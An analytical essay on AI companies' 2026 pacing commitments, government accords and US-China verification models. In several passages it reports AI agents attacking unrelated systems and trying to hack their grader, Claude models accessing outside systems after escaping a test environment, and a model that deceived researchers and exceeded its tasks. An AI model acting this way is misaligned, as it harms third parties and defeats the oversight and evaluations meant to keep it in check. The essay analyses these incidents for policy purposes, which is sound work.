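In the same week, Anthropic kept a different promise at much greater risk to itself. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense had given it a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree.

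Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar limits. Anthropic sued in March. Its executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year, partly because military contractors might also stop using Claude. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

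Any company can publish rules about how customers may use its product, so before February the two limits were close to cheap talk. Once the government challenged them, keeping them became expensive, and a company that didn't mean them would probably have given way. The cost turned out to be partly reducible. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and by November investors were buying Anthropic's shares in a record-breaking stock market debut. Nobody can say how much of that success came from the dispute, but the refusal clearly didn't ruin the company.

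The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will defend particular limits under pressure, but little evidence of whether it would slow down its research, which was never at issue. A foreign government might even have found the episode alarming, because it showed that the US government was prepared to punish a company for setting limits on military use and that another supplier was ready to step in the same day.

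### From a runaway test to the Accord

An incident involving OpenAI's models then gave the industry a reason to reconsider its speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the incident, which is named after OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Without being asked, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The economic damage was minimal and nobody was hurt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August.

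Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports four in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment. Because admitting a failure is embarrassing, the admission is more credible than a claim of success. But companies choose what to admit. The public learned only from a *New York Times* report in late September, which Basu summarises, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

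*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace" automated AI research. Pacing means slowing the improvement of the most capable models without stopping it. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They made no commitments, and the statement explained that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

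John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination". With the Stag Hunt scores used earlier, a company would race if it saw a 40% chance of its rivals slowing down, and would slow down if it saw a 55% chance. Learning that senior people at every rival share its worries could move a company from racing to slowing down. However, a company that planned to race would also like its rivals to slow down, so it would have no reason to stop its staff from signing.

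Amodei was firmer on 12 September, when he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that the United States seek agreement with its rivals. Anthropic committed to providing that access without waiting for others. He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time.

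Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Amodei's three-step plan within hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, and Washington called it a hoax. Endorsing the plan required almost no sacrifice, because two of the steps required other people to act first, and an executive could support those steps and carry on as before.

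OpenAI soon made more expensive gestures. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety problems. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Cancelling a nearly finished product is a sunk cost. But a model that disobeys its users is also hard to sell, so a company that cared only about its customers might have cancelled it too.

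News came the next day that Altman would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could matter because public shareholders might object to a costly pause. But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, from private investors, who would also want a return. Outsiders can see that the sale hasn't happened but not why, and a company that expected a poor price might have given the same explanation.

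On the same day, 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it too. An independent board committee should oversee all this and make sure problems are fixed.

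The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Signing does give the companies a slight incentive to keep their promises, since a later scandal would look worse for a company that had promised independent audits. But because every company in the group signed the same text, signing can't distinguish the careful ones from the rest. Its supporters disagreed about what they had achieved. According to Basu, Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

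Another part of the administration's policy, a voluntary framework under which the government reviews the most advanced models, was not public. It grew out of an executive order of 2 June. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. A confidential review can reassure the officials who take part, but nobody else knows what a company has agreed to, so nobody else would notice if it broke the agreement.

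### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these promises concern work that outsiders can't see, which is why Amodei put embedded evaluators first. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

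The comparison with banks is only partly right, because a bank examiner works for the state, which can demand documents and punish the bank, whereas an evaluator is there by the company's consent. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could only complain in public. That would still damage Anthropic, and more so the longer the arrangement had lasted. An evaluator inside the company therefore helps tie the company's hands on its other promises, because an outsider with its own reputation to protect can notice when the company breaks them.

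METR has already published at least one uncomfortable finding. It reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That would alarm people worried about losing control of AI, but it might delight investors. A harder test for METR will be publishing a finding that no audience likes, such as evidence that a company had broken its own rules to ship a product on time.

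### Anthropic's November steps

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing that could block a model's training or release, embedded evaluators, and safety gains to match each gain in capability. Companies would also have to wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic took several steps of its own at the same time. Parekh notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments.

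After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it immediately. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its security isn't good enough by then. It has paused public releases of new frontier models until it has better software for detecting misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to making them safe, and was moving more than 100 others.

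The table compares the year's main promises and actions, as they stood in early December.

| Step | What the company or its staff promised or did | Type of cost | Who can check it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff statement, July | Asked the government for tools to pace AI | Cheap talk | Anyone can read the names | Amodei took up the idea in September |
| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | Evaluators with access like an employee's | Tying hands | The evaluators | Six METR staff at Anthropic |
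| Rivals' endorsements, September | Support for pacing | Cheap talk | Nobody | OpenAI made evaluator agreements in November |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | No release | Sunk cost | Customers | OpenAI released a successor by November |
| OpenAI's share offering, 29 September | No sale until it can make "confident safety decisions" | Sunk cost, eased by private funding | Anyone can see the delay but not the reason | OpenAI sought at least $30 billion privately |
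| White House Accord, 29 September | Four layers of control | Tying hands, weakly | Outside auditors, with no regulator | Anthropic and OpenAI have outside evaluators |
| OpenAI's evaluators, November | Access for four organisations | Tying hands | The evaluators, within an agreed scope | Agreements in place |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 30 November | No use of a new model to improve later ones | Installment cost | Probably METR | Applies to each new frontier model |
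| Anthropic's training delay, 30 November | At least six weeks | Sunk cost | Probably METR | Training moved to January |
| Anthropic's release pause, November | No new frontier models for the public | Sunk cost, growing with time | Customers | In force on 30 November |

The six-week delay is probably the most convincing signal. Amodei points out that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. Anthropic can't get the time back, and it acted before any rival had agreed to do the same. Anthropic also says that no security incident prompted the delay, which matters because a delay to fix a security problem would not have shown restraint.

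Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but The Straits Times reports that they were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading may reflect many things. If investors were rewarding the delay, Anthropic recovered some of what the delay cost it, and rivals may conclude that they can afford caution too, though they would also have more reason to suspect that the delay was good marketing.

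### What the critics want

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the waiting period is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that it takes six more generations of models to reach one that nobody can stop, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days then add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants the law to require, would add up to 360 to 540 days. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

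The real delay is shorter than even 84 days, because researchers can go on using the previous model. If a new model lets them work 20% faster, they do as much in 14 days with the old model as in about 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose only 2.3 days. They would lose 7 days if the new model doubled their speed, and 12.6 if it made them ten times faster. The wait therefore slows Anthropic little now but would slow it more if self-improvement accelerated. That supports Amodei's claim that a short wait can keep a new model from immediately starting on the next one, but the promise is a weak signal today because the delay is still small. Anthropic also calls the wait an experiment, so the company could end it just as the delay became large.

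Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the promises because Anthropic, by trying to lead in both capability and safety, encourages others to race on both. He thinks that even the best current safety practices are "woefully inadequate", so improvements in them may not make up for the faster development that comes with them. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the whole field, but says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic only sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing.

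Amodei also rejects stopping altogether, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise is nearly impossible to test, since only Anthropic's leaders know what they believe, and they have a strong incentive to remain optimistic.

The proposal for a law is harder to dismiss as marketing, because a company that wanted only a reputation for caution could have stopped at voluntary steps, which it can drop at any time. Amodei asks for rules that would bind Anthropic, wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and says that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. The proposed rules would not apply to smaller companies, though critics have accused Anthropic of using regulation to hold back competitors.

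A rival close to the lead has better grounds for suspicion. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all developers slow down together, the leader keeps its lead. A leading company therefore gives up much less by calling for rules that bind everyone than by slowing down alone. OpenAI and Google could better judge Anthropic's sincerity by what it does while they are still free to race.

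### Have releases slowed?

Anthropic's model releases have slowed because it has paused them. A slowdown is much harder to find at other companies. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early in September and two more GPT-6 models later that month, a pace that Gangwar calls "breakneck". It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, but customers were using GPT-6.2 Astra by November. The cancellation seems to have delayed OpenAI by weeks at most. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in November that Google was still speeding up, having released four new models in seven weeks.

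It is too early to say that pacing has failed, since Anthropic announced its main steps only at the end of November and training a model takes months. But the September endorsements did little that autumn to constrain the companies that made them. Google's chief AI executive backed the plan, and Google then released models faster.

Releases are also a poor measure of how fast the technology is improving. A company can stop releasing new models but keep using them internally, where they do the most to speed up research. Anthropic says it has also held back one frontier model from full internal use, which bears more directly on self-improvement than the public pause. To a foreign government, a long gap between releases could mean that an American company has slowed down or that it is keeping its best model to itself.

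## Government agreements to slow AI and how to verify them

Even if every American AI company slowed down, China would have no promise from Washington that the slowdown would last, and the companies would have no promise that Chinese developers would slow down too. An agreement between the two governments could provide both promises. By early December 2026 the governments had agreed to talk about AI, but the United States was still trying to protect its lead and China to catch up.

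### What Washington and Beijing tell each other

After Xi's state visit in September, the US and Chinese governments each published a list of results. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", with the dialogue's next exchange due by November. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has almost the same wording but calls the technology AI.

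The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the American term, "superintelligence". Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and American officials now apply it even to chips and servers. Researchers use it more narrowly, so a Chinese official might wonder whether the channel covers every serious failure or only failures of the most advanced systems.

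Neither list defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Agreeing to the channel committed a government to little, since it can keep quiet whenever a report would embarrass it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later only to launching a "major military operation". Only the first wording clearly covers a system that chooses a single target. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi asked for AI to remain under human control but mentions no military agreement.

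American export controls took effect the same day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by renting computing power abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with "significant" computing power from advanced chips. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with exceptions for American companies. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures.

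Export controls are a costly signal, because American companies lose sales. But an American government would restrict chips whether it wanted to dominate China or only wanted more time to make AI safe. Beijing can therefore infer from the controls that Washington values its lead, but not what Washington would do with it. Bessent encouraged the view that Washington wants dominance by calling the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

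Beijing might also mistake disagreement within the US government for a deliberate signal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the rule followed leaks about American computing power reaching Chinese customers through a Singapore company. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it. The United States still allows sales of the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip. In *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, The Steady State and Jenkins (2026) complain that a government can't claim to be winning a race while it helps its competitor catch up.

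Washington has its own reasons to doubt China's calls for caution. China is behind and would gain if the United States slowed down, so it would make them whether or not it was worried. China's domestic rules are firmer evidence. Since 2023, companies there have had to assess the security of chatbots that could influence public opinion and register their algorithms. This suggests that Beijing could hold its own companies to an agreement, but the rules mainly cover what chatbots tell the public rather than how fast models improve. Bessent also said that China was ordering few H200s while it built up its own chip industry. A government might do that because it expected to be cut off or because it was preparing to race.

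Neither the United States nor China has joined a wider agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit. Ten days earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web (November 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given outside evaluators access or were about to, so signing required them to do little more.

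### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to dispute the common assumption that each country would do better to race whatever the other does. In the game, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and a catastrophe harms both, whoever causes it. The best choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how bad it would be to lose control of the technology, and how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence can be built.

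In a simplified version with two equal states, winning safely is worth 1 point, losing safely is worth nothing, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* points to each state. Each state that races adds a separate 15% chance of catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, worth 0.5 points. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected score is 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If its rival pauses, a state therefore does better to pause too when *C* is above about 2.3. If its rival races, a state does better to pause only when *C* is above about 2.8, because then the extra danger of a second racer outweighs the chance of winning.

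| Assumptions | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk per racer, loser gets 0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 15% risk per racer, loser gets 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5% risk per racer, loser gets 0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race, even if both would prefer a mutual pause. Above the higher threshold, both pause without needing to trust each other. Between the thresholds, each pauses only if it expects the other to, as in the Stag Hunt, so signals of restraint could change the outcome. Roussel and colleagues find a fourth possibility when one state is ahead: the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

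The main result is that a pause can be in both states' interest if they consider a loss of control bad enough. The second row of the table also shows that a leading state has a selfish reason to reassure its rival, because a smaller fear of catastrophe is enough for both states to stop if losing the race would not mean being dominated.

The most important assumption is the 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But presidents make the decision, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A government that put the risk at 0.1% would join a pause only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least 499 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and open letters as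 evidence that concern is growing, including a finding that 64% of Americans oppose building superintelligence until it is safe. Public concern may put pressure on leaders, but it doesn't show that leaders share it.

### Why an agreement has a clock

A state that wants to pause needs to find out whether its rival has also paused, and early enough to respond if it hasn't. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time the state would have. In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader when both countries pause. If the follower then secretly continued, it would take 12 months to catch up. At first, 81% of its progress comes from learning from the leader, so it slows down as the gap closes and there is less to learn.

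During the pause, both countries keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that began cheating two years into the pause would therefore catch up in 5.7 months, even though it started from the same distance behind. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the other country has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

Gan scores the outcomes for each country. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 points, an open race 1.0, and secretly breaking out without being caught in time 3.2. A country that is caught in time ends up in the race. If the chance of being caught in time is *P*, cheating is worth 1.0*P* + 3.2(1 − *P*), so a country will comply if *P* is at least 32%. The window for catching a cheater shrinks, so monitoring has to become more intensive to keep *P* that high, and each country loses 27 points for every expected finding per month.

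| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed | Cost to each country | Restraint minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so both countries prefer the agreement until month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.9 months. After that, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, restraint becomes more valuable and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

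Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. With the same parameter values, however, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced AI first. The dates therefore matter most if a rival could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

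The example may also be too optimistic about what governments would accept. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If a government insisted on holding that chance to 10%, it would need about 0.19 findings per month at the start of the pause. This would cost 5.2 points, while the gain from cooperating is 1.5. Monitoring would have to cost less than a third as much for both countries to agree.

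Greater danger can either help or undermine an agreement to pause. In the game by Roussel and colleagues, a worse catastrophe makes states more willing to pause. In Gan's model, greater danger can also make the threat to punish cheating less credible. In one scenario, racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather stay paused than join a race, and the follower has nothing to fear from being caught. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and by month 10.4 the agreement has again become too expensive to monitor.

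### What inspectors could and couldn't check

Gan outlines an inspection system based on a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited facilities. Each method would leave gaps and expose something the host country might want to keep secret.

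| What inspectors examine | What they could learn | What they could miss | What the host gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Whether the stock matches sales and production records | Smuggled chips, secret production, chips rented abroad | Its total capacity and its suppliers |
| Power use | How hard a site is working | Whether the work is training or serving customers | Where its most valuable sites are |
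| Training runs | How much computing a run used, and whether its records are genuine | Runs at undeclared sites | Code, data and training methods |
| Models in use | What a model can do in tests | Undeclared models, and abilities a model hides | Weaknesses, and military or intelligence uses |

Inspectors could check a training record by taking a saved copy of the model from partway through the run, repeating a short stretch of training and comparing the result with the next saved copy. This would expose a false record but would not detect a second run somewhere else. Inspectors also could not track research ideas. A researcher who found a way to train the same model with half the computing power could defeat the purpose of an agreement without using more chips.

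The hidden programme might be small. In Gan's calibration, 1.7% of the leader's computing power would be enough to support the follower's own research. If a cheat used its hidden chips as efficiently as the leader does, inspectors who lost track of chips equivalent to 2% of the leader's stock could miss the entire programme. They would also have to look beyond both countries, because Chinese companies have been renting American chips in overseas data centres. American manufacturers know how many chips they have sold, but if export controls lead China to replace those chips with its own, inspectors will depend on Chinese factories' records.

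Two countries that agreed to continue safety research could argue about which experiments counted, because work on making a model follow instructions can also make it more useful. The argument would use up time that a government needs to respond to a breach. A 1989 American assessment of nuclear arms control, which Gan cites, treated collecting information, judging how much a breach matters and responding in time as separate tasks.

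Inspection can also make a country less secure. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance may also reveal vulnerabilities. A list of data centres with their power supplies would help a rival plan sabotage, and training records would help it catch up. Gan's model leaves out this harm. If the secrets were worth 0.3 points to each country, the agreement in the example would last about 12 months instead of 18.9. Inspectors could use sealed devices that report only whether a run stayed below the limit, but then both countries would have to trust the devices.

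### Would a threat bring China to the table?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual one. The obvious way to throttle Chinese AI would be to tighten the limits on chips and rented computing power.

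Gan's model gives some support to the premise. If the leader could expect 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. At 60%, it would last until month 2.9. But letting China catch up wouldn't solve the problem. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for any agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring. Terms that gave China more of the benefits of AI while preserving the gap in capability might avoid both difficulties, though China would have to trust the United States to keep sharing them.

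A threat to throttle China, like any threat, works only if its target expects compliance to make the punishment sufficiently less likely. Suppose China would lose 50 points from throttling and 20 from a mutual slowdown. If it expects a 90% chance of throttling when it refuses and 30% when it agrees, agreeing reduces its expected loss from throttling by 30 points. That is more than the 20 it would lose by slowing down, so it accepts. If it expects a 70% chance even after agreeing, the reduction is only 10 points, so it refuses.

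The November rule probably raised both chances. It showed that Washington was willing to act, but the announcement listed nothing China could do to get the rule lifted. American officials also use chip controls to protect a military advantage and to respond to cyberattacks, so they would still have reasons to keep the controls if China made a concession on the pace of AI.

The United States might also want to keep the controls after a deal. Rhodium Group describes an argument, which it associates with Anthropic and others who favour tight controls, that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Slowing the follower's research also gives the leader longer to respond to cheating. In Gan's figures, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months at the start. Keeping the controls would therefore make a pause safer for Washington, but Washington would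 have to offer to relax them.

The threat may also weaken over time. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would give the United States 12 times as much computing power as China in 2027. By 2030 the ratio could be 17 if Chinese chip production disappoints, or 5 if it goes well. If throttling set China back by only 30 points instead of 50, China would refuse even in the first case above, because it would lose 20 points by agreeing and avoid losing only 18. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and others argue that controls make the threat weaken faster by pushing China to make its own chips.

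A threat of throttling could therefore make a deal more likely if Washington tied it to a specific limit on AI development and said in advance which controls it would lift and when. If Washington lifted some controls after each successful inspection, China could test the promise in stages instead of relying on it all at once. The November controls had no such terms, and Beijing probably saw them as an attempt to keep China behind no matter what it agreed to.
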